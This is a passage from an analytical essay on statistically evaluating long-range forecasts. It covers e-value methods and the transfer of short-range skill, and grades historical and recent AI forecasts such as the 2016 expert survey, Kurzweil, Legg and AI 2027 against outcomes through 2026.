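Compounding bets requires each one to settle before the evaluator places the next. Yearly forecasts with ten-year windows don't allow this, because nine earlier bets are always still open. The solution in Henzi and Ziegel, and in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* by Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), is to split the forecasts into interleaved series. For A there are ten:

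1. The first series holds the windows that open in years 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, the second holds those that open in years 2, 12, 22 and 32, and so on.
2. Windows within a series are disjoint, so the evaluator multiplies their e-values.
3. The evaluator averages the ten products.

The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, so it remains valid even though the windows overlap. Suppose A forecasts 70% every year, the baseline forecasts 50%, and all 41 windows come true. The first series gives 1.4⁵, or 5.4, and the other nine each give 1.4⁴, or 3.8. Their average is 4.0, while multiplying all 41 factors would give almost a million.

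The drawback is that ten series don't reinforce one another. Henzi and Ziegel compared two versions of a statistical model that forecasts rain at Zurich airport, on about 1,600 days. The fuller version was slightly better at every horizon.

| Days ahead | e-value | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.0002 |

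As the evaluator divides the days among more series, the p-values stay tiny, but the e-value falls from strong evidence to almost none. With 1,600 days, the Diebold–Mariano test is a reasonable choice if its assumptions hold. Five decades provide little data for either method.

Splitting the series also weakens the guarantee that one may stop at any time. An evaluator who decides to stop at the end of year 50 has already placed bets on windows that close as late as year 59, and can't withdraw them. The guarantee applies to the fortune in year 59, once those bets have settled. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, use a different test to show how such a guarantee can fail. They ran the test on random data with nothing to detect and stopped at the first run of five zeros, a signal the test did not use. The e-value at that point averaged 1.39, when the average should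 have been at most 1.

An evaluator who can't wait nine more years has to demand more evidence. Henzi and Ziegel suggest stopping only if the fortune would stay above 20 even if every open bet lost. Each series has at most one open bet, and a loss multiplies its money by 0.6, so the fortune has to reach 20/0.6, or about 33. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes another rule, which averages the highest value each series has reached and divides by e × ln h, where h is the number of series. For ten series the divisor is 6.3, so the average has to reach 125.

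In a study of inflation forecasts up to 12 months ahead, Grob and colleagues found that some models' stated uncertainty was badly wrong only in certain episodes, such as the global financial crisis and the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed these episodes, while the running e-values showed when each episode began.

If A's forecasts were all 70% against a baseline of 50%, and all came true, each series would need nine successes to reach 20, eleven to reach 33 and fifteen to reach 125. None of A's series can have more than five successes in fifty years.

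## Judge whether short-range accuracy carries over

Detecting an edge of half a standard deviation took about 34 disjoint windows, which is 340 years of ten-year forecasts but 34 years of one-year forecasts. An evaluator who can't wait another decade to judge forecaster A may therefore measure A's skill at one or two years and assume that it extends to ten. This works only if forecasters who are accurate at the short horizon also tend to be accurate at the long one.

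### Short-range skill times a correlation

Suppose we measure every forecaster's true edge at each horizon, in standard deviations above or below the average forecaster. If the two skills follow a joint normal distribution, then

expected long-range skill = short-range skill × correlation between the two

The table applies this to a forecaster whose one-year accuracy is two standard deviations above average (better than about 98% of forecasters).

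| Correlation between one-year and ten-year skill | Expected ten-year skill | Chance of being above average at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 99.6% |

These figures apply to an evaluator who knows the one-year skill exactly. A real record gives only an estimate, which the evaluator must first shrink towards the average.

A short record can be better evidence of ten-year skill than a long one only if one-year and ten-year skill are correlated strongly enough. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, A's five decades received 39% of the weight in the estimate of A's edge, so they account for 39% of the variation in true ten-year skill. Perfect knowledge of one-year skill would account for a share equal to the square of the correlation, so it is better evidence than the five decades only if the correlation is above √0.39, or about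 0.6.

Nobody can look up the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy, and estimating it requires the long periods the evaluator was trying to avoid. Suppose 200 people with excellent one-year records each make a ten-year forecast on the same day. If the most accurate of them at one year are also optimists about technology, a booming decade will make short-range skill look as if it carries over, and a slump will make it look useless or harmful. Because all 200 people face the same decade, they provide only one noisy estimate of the correlation. If such estimates varied from decade to decade with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over five decades would have a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.5.

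### Running a one-step model forward

Economists face the same choice when they build forecasting models. They can make an iterated forecast, fitting a model to one-step changes and feeding each forecast back in as the input for the next, or they can fit a separate model directly to outcomes at the long horizon.

Iterating a one-year forecast makes better use of a short record than estimating the ten-year relationship directly. Suppose a quantity drifts back towards its average, keeping a share φ of its deviation each year, so that φ¹⁰ is left after ten years. If φ is 0.9, that share is 0.35. With fifty years of data, the usual large-sample formulas give the iterated estimate of it a standard error of 0.24 and the direct estimate 0.34. If φ is 0.5, almost nothing remains after ten years, and the standard errors are 0.002 and 0.18.

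The gain comes from assuming that the same rule governs every step. Suppose instead that the quantity is the sum of two equally variable parts, a slow one that keeps 98% of its deviation each year and random noise that lasts only one year. The correlation between neighbouring years is 0.49, so a model that uses only last year's value will estimate φ at about 0.49, which implies that 0.49¹⁰, or less than 0.1%, of a deviation remains after ten years. The true correlation at ten years is 0.41. The model gives the best one-year forecast that can be made from last year's value alone, but it misses nearly everything that is predictable ten years ahead.

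Small errors in a growth rate also compound. A forecast of 25% annual growth is 4% too high after one year and 50% too high after ten if actual growth is 20%. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) warns that finer time steps make this worse, since a year contains 12 monthly steps but 365 daily ones. If each step is 0.1% too high, the monthly forecast ends the year 1.2% too high and the daily one 44% too high.

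In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested both approaches on 170 monthly American economic series from 1959 to 2002. The table shows the average ratio of the direct forecast's squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a value above 1 means the iterated forecast was more accurate on average. Lags are the past months the model uses.

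| Months ahead | All series, 4 lags | All series, 12 lags | Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | Prices, wages and money, 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

Iterated forecasts were generally more accurate than direct ones, and their advantage grew with the horizon. The exception was prices, wages and money, where iterated models with four lags did worse than direct forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues think these series have long memories that a model with few lags can't capture, much like the slow component in the example above. Using twelve lags removed the problem. But their longest horizon was two years, and a model that forecasts decades ahead would need lags reaching much further back than twelve months.

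An iterated model's stated uncertainty can also be badly wrong. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, studied estimates of how an economic shock plays out over time. Models with few lags gave narrow confidence intervals that often missed the true effect, especially at medium and long horizons, even when the flaw in the model was too small for statistical tests to detect reliably. The intervals became trustworthy only with so many lags that they were as wide as those from direct estimates, so the extra precision had come from assuming that a few lags were enough.

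Some forecasts of AI are iterated models too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the simplest version, with Kokotajlo's figures, AI currently doubles engineers' speed, the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and the milestone arrives at a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. With a ten-month doubling time, it would take three and a half years.

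The forecast also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which recent data can't establish. Although the three authors use the same model, their median dates for the milestone range from November 2027 to January 2030. The dates by which they are 90% confident it will have arrived range from April 2030 to October 2070.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record probabilities. The last column of the table uses a correction that converts a stated probability of 80% into the one that would have matched the results. Rethink Priorities fitted this correction to half of the data, from users with at least 25 forecasts.

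| Horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Corrected value of a stated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 74% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 62% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 58% |

The long-range forecasts had better Brier scores, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. On any one question, forecasts made earlier tend to be worse, and the opposite pattern appears only when the analyst mixes different questions together. In Rethink Priorities' set of 798 resolved Metaculus questions, the scores got slightly worse as the horizon lengthened, from 0.151 to 0.169.

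The last column matters more for judging whether short-range accuracy carries over. Events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger for forecasts beyond one year. Someone who trusted 80% forecasts based on one-year results would have been too confident about longer ones. The author treats the fitted corrections as rough, and PredictionBook's 13 years of data leave room for only two disjoint five-year windows.

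Muehlhauser's article on long-range forecasting reproduces, in a footnote, an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock's team showed real short-range skill, beating the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The chart plots the area under the curve, the measure of discrimination that Tetlock later used for the nuclear forecasts. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters, the tournament's most accurate participants, did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons.

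That is a generous extrapolation, because ten years is almost ten times as long as 375 days, and most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. Readers of the article also pointed out that the shape of the curve depends on the questions. Many asked "Will this happen by a certain date?", and such questions get easier as the date approaches, even for someone who learns only whether the event has already happened. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, at a constant rate. A forecaster who knows only that rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 at the start, 0.15 after six months and 0.03 with one month left. A chart of these scores would make the near future look easier to predict, although the forecaster is equally ignorant about every remaining day.

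Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included longer-range forecasts. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, Muehlhauser compares its short-range forecasts, for one or two years ahead, with its long-range ones, mostly for three to five. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Muehlhauser found these differences smaller than he had expected from Tetlock's description of accuracy declining "toward chance" five years out.

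All this evidence concerns a group's average accuracy. That average can hold up while individual rankings change completely, so that the best forecasters at one year are ordinary at five. Apart from the nuclear and border forecasts of 1988 and 1997, very few long-range forecasts with stated probabilities have come due, so there is little data for checking the rankings.

### A survey about AI in 2025

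We can now check many short-range AI forecasts. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results in a joint article with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

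| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
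| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast beat a "no change" baseline on every benchmark, although the margins depend on the starting value. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. A baseline starting from that score missed by 9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7. On public concern, the median forecast did much worse than the baseline.

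The interval figures are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The 70% for Cybench is the share of people who allowed for a score as high as 82%. We can infer little from it about how often their intervals would be right over many years.

Respondents who expected human-level AI before the end of 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups scored about the same on the five benchmarks, averaging −0.014 for the early group and 0.059 for the late group, where higher is better (p = 0.39). Even a smaller p-value would have been weak evidence that one group forecasts better, because both were scored on the same single year. The aggressive forecasts would have scored better if every benchmark had risen like Cybench, and worse if all had fallen short like SWE-Bench.

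### The 2022 tournament

Another set of forecasts looked up to three years ahead. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Neither group changed its views much. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run.

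By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened and the resulting factor in favour of the experts.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
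| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, which is strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. But multiplying them assumes the outcomes were independent, although all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. Anyone who had known the MATH result in advance would have raised their forecasts for the other three. If both groups would then have agreed on those three, the evidence amounts to only a single factor of two to four. The true figure lies between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the published probabilities.

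The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. General optimism about technology among the experts would produce both their advantage on AI and their larger errors on green technology. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

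The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found correlations near zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate people disagreed about the long run as much as everyone else, so identifying them does not favour either side. Short-range skill may still carry over, since nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right.

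### The AI 2027 scenario and Todd's scorecard

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 and includes many numerical predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, measured how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario, so 100% means exactly on schedule. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, about 75% in July, and 70 to 90% by August.

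Individual results varied widely. The best model had reached 74.5% on SWE-Bench by mid-2025, below the scenario's prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure also depends on how one averages. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Over the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, progress at 84% of the predicted pace would delay the end of the scenario's events to around June 2028, and progress at 58% would delay it to around November 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect the pace to hold, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow, which by itself would make the dates later still.

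Most other forecasters expected less than the scenario did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members of his forecasting panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic.

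Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd was also about right on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but his forecast for the industry's revenue in 2026 may prove too high.

### How many periods these records cover

All these forecasts concern the four years from October 2022 to October 2026. That is long enough for four disjoint one-year windows or two disjoint two-year windows, but less than half of one ten-year window. The records also overlap, since the survey, the scenario, Todd's forecasts and the tournament's last resolved questions all cover much of 2025.

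Most of the misses on AI capabilities and revenue were in the same direction. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too slow is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters hedged the same way, dozens of surprises on different benchmarks came largely from that one speed-up, and forecasters who expected faster progress than their peers beat them repeatedly because of it.

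A forecaster who knows nothing and always predicts faster progress than the consensus would have a 1 in 16 chance of beating it four years in a row, if each year's surprises were independent and equally likely to go either way. If a single trend decided all four years, the chance would be 1 in 2. We can't tell from these four years which is closer to the truth, but the second seems more realistic.

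The records narrow the range of reasonable short-range forecasts. The superforecasters of 2022 predicted much slower progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most of its quantities. A forecaster whose numbers lay between them has done better than both, at least on benchmarks. This helps in judging the same person's forecast for next year.

### Does a good two-year record support a ten-year forecast?

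Relying on short-range records is easiest to justify when the ten-year forecast implies specific results along the way. If someone's path to human-level AI requires certain benchmark scores next year and models don't reach them, the path was wrong, however well short-range skill predicts long-range skill. Short horizons also let forecasters learn. Todd says he had corrected two of his mistakes by the end of 2025. He had given too little weight to the faster trend, and he had read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small when it was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Rethink Priorities points out that a forecaster who draws the wrong lesson from a ten-year forecast may need another ten years to find out.

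Benchmark progress has sometimes also carried over to harder achievements. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new mathematics, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when this would happen was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

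Short-range accuracy may not carry over, because people can agree about the next two years and still disagree about the next ten. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, rather than how fast the scores will rise. If two forecasters give identical probabilities for every benchmark, the Bayes factor between them stays at 1 however many results come in, so their benchmark accuracy provides no evidence about which of them is right about human-level AI.

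Karger and colleagues similarly found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suggest that people search more for confirming evidence when the risk of an embarrassing result is further away. If that is right, a person may make one-year forecasts carefully and thirty-year forecasts carelessly, and we could not tell this from their short-range record.

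Short-range questions are more informative when people with different long-range views answer them differently. Revenue and measured speed-ups of real work are better for this than benchmark scores, because people who distrust benchmarks expect real-world effects to lag behind them. Suppose one forecaster gives a revenue target a 40% chance and another gives it 20%. Reaching the target favours the first by 2 to 1, and missing it favours the second by 1.3 to 1. The odds still move slowly, but the results bear on the long-range disagreement. Epoch AI also recommends collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, partly because the survey's respondents had less data to extrapolate from on those effects than on benchmarks.

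The same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of question.

The 2022 tournament will provide a better test when its next questions resolve in 2030. The organisers can then compare the same people's accuracy at up to three years with their accuracy at about eight. This will be a direct estimate of how far skill carries over, but from a single eight-year window.

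## Apply the procedure to decade-scale AI forecasts

Long-range forecasts of AI go back much further than the 2022 tournament. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and its founders soon published predictions of when machines would match people. But the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 contain only seven disjoint ten-year windows, or three twenty-year windows.

### Who spans more than two windows

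A score difference for each of the seven decades would allow only a weak test of a forecaster. The t-test cutoff would be 2.45, and the test would detect an edge of half a standard deviation about 20% of the time. With three twenty-year windows, the cutoff would be 4.30. But no well-known forecaster has a record covering all seven decades, and few have one covering more than two.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) suggests how thin individual records are. The fuller version of the list contains 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Elon Musk made six, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made three, seven people made two each, and the other 21 made one each. Almost half of the predictions date from 2016 or later.

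The table shows the main cases. The website Boys Who Cried AI collects the early ones, along with many other failures.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet |
| Good: a machine far more intelligent than any person, "more probable than not" | 1965 | 2000 | Not yet |
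| Minsky: a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed by decades |
| Kurzweil: a computer beats the best chess players | 1990 | 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Legg: human-level AI, roughly even odds | 2011 | 2028 | Open |
| AI researchers: 32 separate tasks | 2016 | Various dates | Errors in both directions |
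| AI researchers: a famous open mathematics problem, even odds | 2024 | 2054 | Happened in 2026 |

### Simon and the early optimists

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" by 1985. The forecast passes half of the audit because it has an origin and a due date, and its wording is strict enough that nobody could argue it had come true by then. But Simon gave no probability, and nobody recorded a baseline. If we read the forecast as 90% confidence, Simon gave a 10% chance to what happened, and the outcome favors someone who had answered 50% by a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1.

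Simon had already made several ten-year forecasts with Allen Newell in 1958. Those forecasts ran to 1968 and his later one ran from 1965 to 1985, so they overlap by three years. Simon's record therefore covers at most two nearly separate periods, and the same slow progress in computing hurt his forecasts in both.

One of Simon and Newell's 1958 forecasts was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years, or by 1968. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. An evaluator who considers that result important enough would say the forecast was 28 years too early. One who requires a theorem that mathematicians had long cared about might not count the forecast as fulfilled until 2026, which would make it 58 years too early.

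These famous forecasts may also misrepresent what researchers believed at the time. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed about ten times as many people as made those forecasts, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. An evaluator judging how well AI researchers of that era forecast should give Michie's survey more weight than the famous forecasts.

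### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil has one of the longest records. His 1990 chess forecast extrapolated the steady improvement of chess programs and came true three years before its deadline. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Luu graded him poorly, as did Armstrong's volunteers.

The 105 predictions that the volunteers graded were all made in 1999 for 2019, so they share one twenty-year window. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.2, the 105 predictions would provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ones. The windows for 2009, 2019 and 2029 are also nested, because all three opened in 1999. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for the individual predictions, so nobody can compute a Bayes factor from them.

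Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave his forecast of human-level AI as a distribution. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving it unchanged, as a log-normal curve (a bell curve with a long tail to the right) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. From those two numbers we can calculate a median in 2027, about a 12% chance of arrival within ten years, and a 46% chance by the end of 2026.

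Legg had given an 88% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2021, when his first ten-year window closed, and it didn't. A sceptic who had given 98% would lead him by only 1.1 to 1. If nobody counts today's systems as human-level, a sceptic who had given a 95% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2026 would lead by about 1.8 to 1. Fifteen years of waiting have produced almost no evidence either way, and "human-level" is vague enough that people may still disagree in 2028 about whether AI has reached it.

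Legg has kept to the same date. In a list of predictions made during 2025, the LessWrong writer jessicata quotes him as giving a 50% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) in the next three years. But if human-level AI arrives around 2029, his and Kurzweil's steady forecasts wouldn't count as two separate successes, because both would be right about the same event and Legg has said he formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book.

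### The 2016 survey

The best decade-scale forecasting record in AI belongs to the group of researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the ten-year window closed in the middle of 2026.

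AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording and the median answers for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each researcher saw four tasks chosen at random. Half gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do the task within a year if it chose to.

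This survey passes most of the audit. It has a published list of questions, a fixed origin, fairly precise outcomes and probabilities. It lacks a baseline and a rule for who decides whether a task has been done.

Levermore (2023) graded the tasks in February 2023, using the answers that gave dates. By his count, the experts had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, and about 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random gave 0.31. These figures depend on how the tasks are judged. In the version posted to a discussion forum, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, changing the verdict on two tasks moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

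In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same tasks later in 2023 and found six that AI had done earlier than the median date and six that were late. The first three rows of the table use his dates. The last row adds the two mathematics tasks, which AI has since done.

| Outcome | Tasks, with the median date given in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Years early | Transcribing speech, rebuilding a scene from video, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, explaining moves in a game (all 2026) |
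| Within about a year | Poker (2019), grouping unfamiliar images (2020), sorting long lists (2021), trivia (2021), school essays (2023) |
| Late (not done by 2023) | StarCraft (2020), Angry Birds (2020), Atari games after 20 minutes of practice (2021), folding laundry (2021), phone banking (2022), translating like a bilingual amateur (2023) |
| Decades early | Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (2051), proving theorems publishable in top journals (2066) |

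The theorem task shows how much still depends on the grader's judgment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to a large number of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called them "deeply creative". Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had regarded one of the results as "complete science fiction". The results seem good enough for a top journal, but the survey asked for a system that also comes up with the theorems, and people had posed these problems. The October date doesn't rule the results out, because something a lab did in October was feasible within a year of June.

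### Scoring the ten-year probabilities

Now that the window has closed, we can also score the researchers who gave probabilities. We count 13 tasks as done, the 11 in the first two rows and the two in mathematics. Some of the other 19, including translation, have probably been done since 2023, but we can put limits on the score without settling each one.

If none of the 19 had been done, the average Brier score for the 32 ten-year probabilities would be 0.27. If each had turned out in the way that gave the researchers their best score, the average would be 0.22. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the researchers did at most slightly better than that and may well have done worse. A strict grader who leaves the theorem task open would lower the 0.27 to 0.25, so the verdict on one task out of 32 determines whether that score is worse than always answering 50%.

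The researchers also had trouble telling which tasks would come first. Their median ten-year probabilities averaged 42% for the 13 tasks that AI has done and 40% for the other 19. They gave each mathematics task a 5% chance. Without those tasks, the average for the tasks AI has done would be 48%, so the researchers knew something about the rest, which fits Levermore's result with shuffled dates.

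The survey also contains two sets of forecasts that disagree. Half of the respondents gave ten-year probabilities, which add up to about 13 tasks by mid-2026. The other half gave dates, and linear interpolation between those dates implies about 18. The first group gave a 27.5% chance that AI could write a song good enough for the American top 40 within ten years, and the second gave 50%. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference comes from the wording. Any final count between 13 and 18 would make one half of the survey look well calibrated.

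The same thing happened on a larger scale with human-level AI, which Grace and colleagues defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years. Automation of all occupations should be possible no later than human-level AI, but when respondents were asked about that instead, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

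### The same survey six years later

In 2022 Katja Grace, who led the first survey, asked a new sample the same questions. Alexander found that by 2023 AI had achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the new respondents expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. The respondents expected AI to be able to win at poker in 2027, although it had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and completed five of the tasks, for which the median forecasts were four to ten years.

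Alexander suggests that people tend to forecast a set number of years ahead rather than a particular date, so they always place a task that sounds moderately hard several years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for the tasks moved three years later. The habit did not hurt accuracy in 2016, because moderately hard tasks were in fact about six years away.

The researchers' good result in the first survey did not carry over to the next forecast origin, which is a reason for caution about trusting them on the strength of that survey alone. The two surveys put the same questions to the same population, though most of the respondents differed. They aren't fully separate tests, because both ten-year windows include the years from 2022 to 2026.

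### One decade, 32 tasks

The 2016 survey provides only one independent ten-year period, no matter how many people and tasks it covered. If the correlation between task scores were 0.2, the 32 tasks would be equivalent to about 4.4 independent tasks, and at 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 1.9.

The results suggest that tasks relying on the same technology shared luck. Large language models account for most of the early successes: answering questions, writing essays, explaining moves and writing code. The late tasks are mostly video games and robots. Levermore noticed the same split in 2023. We can reasonably treat the survey as a test of four or five families of technology. Six of the 13 successes came from language models.

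Alexander counted six early errors and six late ones, which partly cancelled, and he calls the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling". But if language models had arrived five years later, the same forecasts, made with the same skill, would all have looked far too optimistic.

### A 28-year miss in mathematics

The December 2024 edition of the survey asked when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. More than 1,000 researchers took part, according to Todd, and their median date was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026. A week later, a group of Fields Medal winners issued a declaration of alarm, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

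In November a second problem was solved. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, write that 2026 will probably be remembered as the year mathematics changed.

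Other people had published forecasts of the same kind of event.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| Users of Metaculus, 17 people | Question opened October 2024 | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| Expert panel, median | 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
| Aidan McLaughlin, AI researcher | 2024 | 60% during 2025 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

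The second row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the third from the monthly survey *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the fourth from jessicata's list.

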